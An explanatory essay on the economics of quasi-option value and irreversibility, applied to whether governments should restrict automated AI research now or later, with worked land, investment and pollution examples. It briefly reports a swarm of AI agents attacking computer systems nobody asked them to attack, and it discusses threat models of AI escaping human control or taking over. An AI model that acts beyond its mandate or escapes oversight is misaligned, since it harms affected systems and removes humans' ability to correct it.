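# Quasi-Option Value and Irreversibility in the Timing of Restrictions on AI Research Automation

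## The decision: restrict automated AI research now or later

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems, for example by writing training code, running experiments and checking results. By late 2026 it was routine at the leading AI companies, and several of the people who run those companies had called for a slowdown. A government considering whether to impose one must decide before it knows how dangerous the practice is. If it acts too late, the harm may be irreversible, but if it acts too early, it may permanently lose a technological lead, or the researchers and investment behind it. Economists analyse such choices using quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use later information if the irreversible step has not yet been taken.

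### How far automation has gone

For most of the field's history, people did every step of AI development themselves. *When AI builds itself* describes how that changed at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Until 2023, employees wrote code and documents by hand. Then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps and can write whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, although code volume is a poor measure of research progress.

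The extreme form of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, and the successor does the same, without human help. Some people worry that progress would then compound. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build one generation of model, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. Five generations then take about 31 months instead of 60, and the fifth takes less than two and a half. This calculation leaves out the limits on real research, where experiments take time to run, chips are scarce, and the easy ideas are found first. Nobody knows how much these limits will slow progress, or when.

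The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

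The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks. Anthropic also redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

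Anthropic publishes its own measure of how much of its research and development AI does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of this work and was fully autonomous in none. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Because Anthropic used its own product to grade that product's contribution, the figures are weak evidence of the exact level of automation. The increase over six months is more credible, provided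 the grading stayed consistent.

Full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, and how near it is remains in dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Better measurement may not settle the dispute soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

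### The restrictions under discussion

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but left open whether anyone should use them.

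A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described what such a slowdown could look like inside the United States. Its *How to pace the US frontier* includes four forms of restriction, which here means government rules that slow, cap or pause AI research automation.

The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The group regards a pause as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. A pause would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile training data for later and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

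A looser rule would set minimum shares of computing power. Companies would devote at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would instead check that the work counted as safety research had been published. A company that counted capability work as safety research would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with its competitors.

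As an alternative to these minimums, the group proposes a lag. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The faster models were improving, the more the lag would restrict companies. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden.

The most ambitious proposal is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, for example, 1% a month. This is a hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Small hazards accumulate, so a company that stays at the ceiling for a year runs a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Three companies that do so for 18 months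 run a combined risk of about 42%, if their risks are independent.

The AI Futures Project chose the ceiling with a total of that size in mind. In its example, unrestrained progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that good regulation could cut this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It concedes that the resulting threshold is "enormously high" compared with aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

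In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

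The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation. One is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's lag but is between a fifth and a third as long. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version of the waiting period as an experiment, but for only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that even the 60-day version would delay superintelligence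 by only about four months.

Companies might also agree on limits among themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

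As of early December 2026, no US federal law imposes any of these restrictions.

### Who wants to slow down, and by how much

Many AI industry leaders support some form of slowdown. According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day. Martin doubts that they will act, because no company wants to slow down without assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. Investors also discourage a slowdown. AI stocks fell after the September statements, and spending on AI infrastructure may reach 2.5% of US output in 2027.

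Amodei favours a slower pace but opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Some critics find his proposals far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. It would resume only if talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

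People who agree about the danger of automated AI research can still disagree about when to restrict it. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff were confident that aggressive restriction would be right once AI could fully automate coding, but they disagreed about whether to start immediately. Some thought starting immediately was clearly good in expectation, while others thought it was neutral or only weakly good.

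### Two losses that may be permanent

A step is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would take a great deal of money or effort, so irreversibility comes in degrees. Restricting automated AI research now and waiting until later may each involve such a step.

Unrestricted automation could produce systems that escape human control, and no one could enforce a law passed afterwards. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but that method fails if the first accident is irreversible. This is why the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risk in advance.

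A restriction could also do lasting damage. While it is in force, a foreign rival may catch up, researchers may move abroad, and investors may build data centres elsewhere. The American lead over China, measured as the number of months China would need to reach present American capability, is short enough for this to matter. Parliament or Congress could repeal the restriction quickly, but repeal would not restore a lost lead.

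A sunk cost is the part of an outlay that nobody can recover. If a company builds a $100 million monitoring centre to comply with a rule and sells it for $30 million after the repeal, its sunk cost is $70 million. Similarly, the sunk cost of a restriction is the part of its cost that is not recovered when the government lifts it. This includes the loss of a research team that has settled permanently in another country, but not most of the loss from sales made six months late, which is temporary.

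### Why "wait and see" settles nothing

Officials facing an uncertain danger often propose to wait and see. Here, that could mean restricting automated AI research now or later, and supporters of either policy can claim to be cautious. Under Amodei's "waiting period", a new model is not used for research while people examine it. If a legislator prefers to wait for stronger evidence before voting for that period, the model is used for research in the meantime.

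Whether caution favors restricting now or deferring depends on which step is irreversible. If it is automation, caution favors restricting now, because the government can lift a restriction if the news is good but cannot reverse a runaway process if the news is bad. If it is the restriction, caution favors deferring, because the government can still restrict later but cannot undo the losses from having restricted early. If both are partly irreversible, as seems likely, a general preference for caution doesn't settle the choice. It is clearer to name the options by what the government does: restrict now, or defer restriction.

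*Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to verify and enforce a slowdown. These tools are compatible with restricting automated AI research now or later, and they would make a later restriction workable without committing anyone to an early one.

### Comparing the options in numbers

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It makes it possible to compare a certain cost with an uncertain catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that unrestricted automation causes a loss of $300 billion, and that a restriction would prevent this at a permanent cost of $20 billion. The expected loss without the restriction is $30 billion, so restricting is $10 billion better than never restricting.

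Discounting converts future amounts into present ones. At a rate of 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 today, and a sum due in t years is worth that sum divided by 1.05ᵗ. If the government in the example defers its restriction by a year, the $20 billion cost falls to about $19 billion in today's money, which saves about $1 billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the $300 billion loss happens during that year, deferral adds $3 billion in expected losses, and the government ends up about $2 billion worse off than if it had restricted at once.

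That comparison assumes that the government will restrict next year regardless of what it learns. If it might instead learn that there is no danger, it could avoid the $20 billion, and deferring would be better if the chance of avoiding it were worth more than about $2 billion today.

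## Quasi-option value and how it is calculated

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the chance to avoid a cost after learning more. Analysts usually replace each uncertain benefit with its expected value and approve a project if the total is positive. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out what this method misses.

### Where the idea came from

Two articles published in 1974 reached much the same result. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness whose benefits were unknown but might be learned later. They showed that preserving it has extra value when the decision maker takes this learning into account, and they called this extra value quasi-option value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry examined a plan for a ring highway around Paris that threatened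 public forests. He proved that planners who rely on expected values take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and a sure sum equal to its expected value.

The geysers of Yellowstone National Park show why the two choices are not symmetrical. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, point out that the hot water beneath the park could generate electricity. If the United States preserves the geysers and later needs the energy, Congress can change the law. But if power companies draw off the water, the pressure will eventually fall until the geysers stop permanently.

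### The calculation in two periods

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the simplest version. In the first period, the owner of a tract of land either preserves it (0) or develops all of it (1). Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period.

B₁(0) and B₁(1) are the first-period net benefits of preserving and developing. B₂(0,θ) and B₂(1,θ) are the second-period net benefits, in present value. The letter θ (theta) stands for whatever is uncertain, such as the medical value of an undiscovered plant. The owner learns θ at the start of the second period. E[ ] means the expected value of the expression in brackets, and max{ } means the larger of the items listed.

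An owner who develops at once can expect

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1,θ)].

An owner who preserves the land, and knows that the answer is coming, will pick the better use when it arrives. Preserving is then worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}].

If no answer is coming, the owner has to choose the second-period use on present expectations, and preserving is worth only

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two amounts:

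E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}.

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. With learning, the owner picks the better use in each possible case, and the average is taken afterwards. Without learning, the owner averages across the cases first and then picks one use for all of them.

Fisher shows that the difference is never negative by using Jensen's inequality. By this theorem, the average of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as large as the function of the average, and taking a maximum is a convex function. The result also follows directly, because the better use in every case is worth at least as much as preservation and at least as much as development, so its average value is at least as high as the average value of either. An owner who learns θ can always ignore it, so learning it for free cannot make the owner worse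 off on average.

### A worked example

Suppose development in the second period will turn out to be either $60 million better or $40 million worse than preservation, with equal odds. The second-period value of preservation counts as zero.

Without learning, the expected gain from developing later is ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = $10 million. This is more than zero, so the owner plans to develop. With learning, the owner develops in the good case and preserves the land in the bad one, for an expected gain of ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = $30 million. The quasi-option value is therefore 30 − 10 = $20 million.

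Developing at once brings the same expected $10 million in the second period, plus whatever the owner gains in the first period by not waiting. It beats preservation only if that first-period gain is more than $20 million. An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would develop at once for any first-period gain above zero.

The $20 million also equals the $40 million loss the owner would want to undo, multiplied by its probability of one half. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets the value this way and treats it as a "shadow tax" on development. A $20 million tax on early development would lead an owner who ignored learning to make the right choice. So would a $20 million subsidy for preservation, which is how Arrow and Fisher first presented the idea.

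In AI research automation, unrestricted automation corresponds to development, and a restriction corresponds to preservation. Quasi-option value is then a reason to restrict now, provided the restriction has no large sunk costs of its own.

### What makes the value large or small

Quasi-option value is highest when the options are close in expected value. In the following table, the outcomes stay at +$60 million and −$40 million, and only the odds change.

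| Chance of the good outcome | Best plan without learning ($ million) | Expected result with learning ($ million) | Quasi-option value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (preserve) | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 0 (either) | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 (develop) | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 (develop) | 54 | 4 |

At 90% the owner is already fairly sure that development is right, so news will rarely change the plan. The quasi-option value also grows with the stakes. If the outcomes were +$110 million and −$90 million with equal odds, the expected gain would still be $10 million, but the quasi-option value would rise from $20 million to $45 million.

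Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the method to a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and developing the area would have destroyed it. A perennial crop could save farmers the cost of replanting every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preservation would bring any such benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that development would bring a benefit, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. On these figures, development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

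Estimates from real decisions are scarce and point in different directions. The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes several. In Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed only 158 people about improving the water at Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated that giving up the chance to learn for a year before committing had a cost equal to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much help in estimating quasi-option value for AI.

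The handbook also warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's benefits as a separate item. In the land example, an owner who values preservation at $30 million has already counted the gain from learning. Adding another $20 million would count it twice.

### Three necessary conditions

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning. The land example shows what happens when any one of them is missing.

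If the owner already knows that later development will gain $60 million, the best plan is worth $60 million with or without further study, so the quasi-option value is zero.

Irreversibility matters because an owner who has already developed the land cannot use later news. If the owner could restore the land at no cost, news would be worth $20 million after either development or preservation, so it would give no reason to prefer one over the other. Michael Hanemann, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), treats quasi-option value as what information is worth after preserving minus what it is worth after developing, which is zero if development is completely irreversible.

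The same calculation applies when development can be reversed at a cost. If restoring the land costs $10 million, an owner who develops too early loses $10 million in the bad case instead of $40 million. The first-period gain needed to justify early development then falls from $20 million to $5 million. Likewise, the risk of losing an AI lead or human control would justify a long delay only if the loss would be both large and hard to repair.

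If the owner has no prospect of learning anything, they will face the same choice next period with the same beliefs, so keeping the choice open gains nothing. It also gains nothing if what they learn cannot change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, shows that quasi-option value is zero if all the possible news is good or all of it is bad.

An unreliable study can fail in the same way. Suppose the owner of the land commissions a study that predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, whichever outcome is coming. Development then has an expected gain of $40 million after a favourable report and an expected loss of $20 million after an unfavourable one. The owner develops only after a favourable report, which has a 50% chance, so preserving is worth $20 million and the quasi-option value is $10 million. If the study were right only 60% of the time, the expected gain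 after an unfavourable report would be exactly zero. The owner would still have no reason to cancel the development, so the study would be worth nothing. Similarly, a government that defers a decision to see another evaluation of AI models gains from waiting only if some possible result would change the decision.

All these calculations assume that the news arrives whether or not the owner develops. Fisher and Krutilla call this a "very important assumption" and defend it for wild land, where knowledge comes from studying plants rather than from clearing their habitat. The assumption is less reliable for AI, since some dangers may become visible only when people use the technology.

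### Choices of degree

The all-or-nothing choice considered so far fits a pause on AI research automation, but not a rule that sets the length of a lag or the share of computing power that companies may use for research. The natural extension of the theory to such rules would be that a decision maker who expects to learn more should take a smaller irreversible step today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and it does not always hold.

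Graham-Tomasi (1985) proved a version of the result for land with diminishing returns to both development and preservation. If the owner will learn the truth before the second period, it is optimal to develop less in the first. The more general 1993 model needs further conditions, because a smaller step makes later information more useful but also gives up benefits today, and the gain has to exceed that loss. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents evidence that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The theory therefore supports conclusions about whether to restrict now or defer more firmly than conclusions about how strict the rule should be.

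### Other values with similar names

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for something else. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that people may value a park's continued availability even if they are unsure they will ever visit. Later economists traced this value to risk aversion, the willingness to pay to avoid a gamble. It resembles an insurance premium, and it can be negative because preservation also has risks, such as floods or power failures in a valley without a dam. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion and is never negative in the two-period calculation.

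Quasi-option value also differs from the value of information, which is what the news would be worth to an owner free to make the best choice in both periods. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth if the owner preserves the land at first. Suppose developing at once would gain $25 million in the first period. That is more than $20 million, so the owner should develop and will have no use for the news. The value of information is therefore zero, but the quasi-option value is still $20 million, because an owner who did preserve the land would gain that much from the news. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information.

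Real option value comes from the study of business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, found that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information the firm expects to gain by waiting is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up the option, so it should count the option's value as a cost of the project. Real option value is what the opportunity is worth if the firm can postpone the investment, minus what it is worth if the firm must invest now or never.

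Fisher argued that real option value and quasi-option value were the same. He put the benefits of land into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas and arrived at the expression for quasi-option value given above. If the two were the same, environmental economists could have borrowed a large body of results from finance. Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof in their 2005 article, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*.

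The land example shows how the quantities can differ. In this table, the second-period outcomes are again +$60 million and −$40 million with equal odds, and only the first-period gain from developing immediately changes.

| First-period gain from developing at once ($ million) | Best first step | Quasi-option value ($ million) | Value of information ($ million) | Real option value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
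| −5 | Preserve | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | Preserve | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | Develop | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an owner who must develop now or never would develop, and would expect 5 + 10 = $15 million. An owner who can postpone expects $30 million. The real option value is the difference, $15 million. It subtracts what the owner gives up by waiting, which quasi-option value does not. Fisher overlooked this sacrifice by assuming in the proof that the owner would preserve the land at first even without expecting to learn. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, show that the two values coincide in some cases of this kind. One is when the owner would preserve at first either way and the chance to develop later would be worth nothing without new information.

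Christian Traeger worked out the general relation in *What's the Option?* (2013), later published as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). Traeger defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones, and real option value as the net value of postponing if one will learn. A third term, "simple option value", is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything new. The correct rule is to act now only if the project's net present value, compared with never doing it, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. In the middle row, the net present value is $15 million, which is less than the $30 million sum of the quasi-option value ($20 million) and the simple option value ($10 million), so the owner should preserve the land for now.

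Leaving out the simple option value can reverse the decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal odds, so its net present value is 1. Money received one period later is worth 90% as much as money received now. The quasi-option value is then 0.45, and an analyst who compared only that with the net present value would invest at once. But the simple option value is 0.9, so postponing is worth 1.35 in total, which is more than the 1 from investing now.

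Traeger considers real option value a more straightforward guide to decisions, because a positive value means it is better to postpone. Quasi-option value is more useful for explaining the decision, because it separates the value of learning from the other effects of delay. This matters for AI policy, where people disagree about how much we would learn from a delay.

### The Dixit–Pindyck threshold

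The two-period model suits a decision with a single review date. Many investors can act at any time, however, while the value of the project keeps changing. Pindyck surveyed the research on such decisions in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991), and the book with Dixit gives a rule for them. Let V be the present value of the completed project and I its sunk cost. The ordinary rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. The Dixit–Pindyck rule is to hold back until V reaches a higher threshold:

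V* = [β/(β−1)] · I

The number β (beta) is greater than 1 and depends on three quantities. The first is r, the risk-free interest rate. Next is δ (delta), the yearly income from the completed project as a fraction of V, which the investor gives up by holding back. The last is σ (sigma), the volatility of V, or roughly the typical size of its percentage changes over a year. Together they determine β as the positive solution of

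½σ²β(β−1) + (r−δ)β − r = 0.

The threshold follows from two requirements. While the investor waits, the opportunity is worth A·Vᵝ, where A is a constant. At the threshold, this must equal V* − I, the profit from investing. The two values must also rise at the same rate there as V increases, because otherwise the investor could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. The second requirement gives β·A·(V*)ᵝ = V*. Substituting V* − I for A·(V*)ᵝ gives β(V* − I) = V*, which rearranges to the formula above.

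If r = δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, the middle term of the equation disappears, leaving 0.02β(β−1) = 0.04, so β(β−1) = 2 and β = 2. The threshold is V* = 2I. An investor should not spend $100 million on the project until it is worth $200 million. When it is worth $100 million, investing immediately would bring no profit, but the opportunity to invest later is worth $25 million.

The multiple is sensitive to volatility and to δ, the cost of holding back. With the same r and δ, a volatility of 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 1.4I, and a volatility of 0.4 raises it to about 3.7I. At a volatility of 0.2, raising δ from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers the threshold from 2I to about 1.4I.

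The formula assumes that V changes gradually, that information about it keeps arriving without any investment, and that no competitor can take the opportunity away. An AI catastrophe would change V suddenly, and rival countries are an important part of the problem, so the multiple of two should not be applied directly to AI policy. The higher threshold would also apply to whichever step has the sunk cost, whether unrestricted automation or a restriction.

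## Sunk costs and sunk benefits: two irreversibilities in one model

In the land example, only development was irreversible. A rule against pollution often involves two irreversible steps. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes in which nutrients from sewage feed algae and harm the trout. If a town starts treating its sewage too late, another species may have replaced the trout, which may never return even when the water is clean. Failing to act can therefore be irreversible, but building a treatment plant is also hard to reverse, because a town that later learns the lake was never in danger cannot get its money back.

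In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) uses "sunk benefit" to mean the irreversible damage that an environmental policy prevents. Conventional cost-benefit analysis overlooks both this benefit and the policy's sunk cost. Ignoring the sunk cost biases the analysis toward immediate adoption, while ignoring the sunk benefit biases it against immediate adoption. A restriction on AI research automation can have both a sunk cost and a sunk benefit.

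### A pollution policy, now or in ten years

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a government that can end a form of pollution today or wait ten years to decide. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and about 2% of the accumulated pollution decays each year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, with equal odds of each. The policy would end emissions permanently and cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. The discount rate is 4%.

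A ton emitted today does $20 of damage in its first year and less in each later year as it decays. Discounting and decay together shrink the damage by 6% a year, so its present value is 20/0.06, or about $333. The factories therefore cause $100 million of damage with each year's emissions, and if they continue forever, the total is worth $2.5 billion today. In general, the present value of the damage from permanent emissions is

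D(θ) = Eθ / [r(r + δ)],

where θ is the yearly damage per ton, E is yearly emissions, r is the discount rate and δ is the decay rate (not the income rate that δ stood for in the previous section). Since the policy brings $2.5 billion of benefits for $2 billion, conventional analysis recommends adopting it at once.

If the government defers, it will adopt the policy in ten years only if the damage turns out to be $30 a ton. At $10 a ton, the benefits would be $1.25 billion, which is less than the cost. The policy breaks even at $16 a ton.

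Pindyck compares the options using two quantities. The opportunity cost of adopting now, FC, is what the government would save by deferring. It would avoid paying K, the $2 billion cost, today, and would have only a one-in-two chance of paying it T years later:

FC = K(1 − ½e⁻ʳᵀ).

The factor e⁻ʳᵀ is today's value of a dollar due in T years, or 67 cents when T is ten. FC is therefore $1.330 billion.

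The opportunity benefit of adopting now, FB, is the damage that deferring would allow:

FB = D(θ₀)(1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) + ½D(θ₁)e⁻ʳᵀ.

Here θ₀ is the current damage of $20 and θ₁ is the low value of $10. The first term, $0.824 billion, is the damage from ten more years of emissions. The second, $0.419 billion, is the damage from emissions after that, which continue only if the government learns that the damage is low. FB is therefore $1.243 billion. FC is $0.087 billion larger, so the government should defer, even though adopting now would be better than never adopting.

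The result also follows from comparing the quasi-option value with the cost of delay. Adopting now is worth $0.5 billion. If the government were going to adopt in ten years regardless of what it learned about the damage, the policy would be worth only $0.335 billion today, so the delay costs $0.165 billion. But a government that waits can decline to adopt if the damage proves low, saving the $0.75 billion by which the policy's cost would exceed its benefits. A one-in-two chance of that saving in ten years is worth $0.251 billion today. This quasi-option value exceeds the cost of the delay by the same $0.087 billion, apart from rounding.

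### What slower decay changes

Pindyck then halves the decay rate to 1%, which makes the damage harder to reverse. FC stays the same, but FB rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should now adopt the policy immediately.

Only the sunk cost of the policy creates quasi-option value in this model. The sunk benefit is an ordinary cost of delay, which would exist even if the government already knew how harmful the pollutant was. The decay rate affects FB only by changing D(θ), the present value of the damage. If the longer-lasting pollutant did one-sixth less damage per ton each year, FB would return to exactly $1.243 billion. Each ton does the same damage however much pollution is already there, so past emissions never change what the government should do next or how useful later information will be.

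The irreversible loss that people fear most from AI research automation is one that would leave governments unable to act on what they had learned. Pindyck's two-period model does not include this kind of loss.

### The good news principle

In Pindyck's example, greater uncertainty about the harm weakens the case for acting early. The following table shows what happens when the possible values of the damage change. In the last row, which extends Pindyck's example, the current damage is also $25 a ton.

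| Possible future damage per ton | Decay rate | FC ($ billion) | FB ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or $30 (average $20) | 2% | 1.330 | 1.243 | Defer |
| $10 or $30 (average $20) | 1% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Adopt now |
| $0 or $40 (average $20) | 2% | 1.330 | 0.824 | Defer |
| $0 or $40 (average $20) | 1% | 1.330 | 0.989 | Defer |
| $10 or $40 (average $25) | 2% | 1.330 | 1.449 | Adopt now |

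Widening the range from $10–$30 to $0–$40 raises the advantage of deferring from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Even the slower decay rate no longer justifies immediate adoption.

This is because the high value appears in neither formula. If the damage proves high, the government will have the policy in place after year ten whether or not it deferred. If the damage proves low, a government that adopted early has wasted money, and the lower the damage, the greater the waste. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle", because the value of deferring depends only on the outcome that is good news for society. The name adapts the "bad news principle" that Ben Bernanke proposed in 1983 for business investment. Under that principle, a firm thinking of postponing an investment should consider how badly it might turn out, because postponing would let the firm avoid the bad outcomes. Low damage,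 though good for society, is the equivalent bad outcome for a government that has already paid for the policy.

The good news principle holds only if the average damage stays fixed. In the last row of the table, the worst case is worse but the best case is no better, so the average damage rises and the government should adopt now. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns against confusing greater uncertainty with a higher average, since the possibility of a catastrophe usually raises both the expected benefit of prevention and the uncertainty about it. If researchers discovered a new way for automated AI research to go disastrously wrong, that would normally raise the expected harm, so the good news principle would be no reason to defer.

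The principle also reverses when the policy can be undone but the harm cannot. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes a pollutant that stays in the air for many years. The government can relax its limits on emissions if the pollutant proves less harmful than expected, but it cannot remove what is already there if the pollutant proves more harmful. Only bad news then reveals a mistake that the government cannot undo, so greater uncertainty favours stricter limits now. This example assumes that harm rises more than proportionally with the amount of pollution, whereas the two-period model assumes that it rises in exact proportion.

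### If part of the cost can be recovered

Pindyck has so far assumed that the government cannot undo the policy. He next supposes that it can repeal the policy in year ten and recover a fraction φ (phi) of the $2 billion cost. If the cost includes yearly expenses that end with the policy, repeal recovers part of it without a refund, by avoiding the expenses not yet paid.

Repeal makes sense only if the damage is low and the government would recover more than the $1.25 billion of damage that renewed emissions would cause. It must therefore be able to recover at least 62.5% of the cost. Below that level, the right to repeal is worthless and the earlier results stand. Above it, the formulas become

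FC = K[1 − ½(1 + φ)e⁻ʳᵀ] and FB = D(θ₀)(1 − e⁻ʳᵀ).

If 90% of the cost is recoverable, FC falls from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion because adopting early by mistake costs much less. FB also falls, from $1.243 billion to $0.824 billion, because emissions resume after good news whether or not the government adopted early. FC is now lower than FB, so the government should adopt now. The choice switches from waiting to adopting when about 75% of the cost is recoverable.

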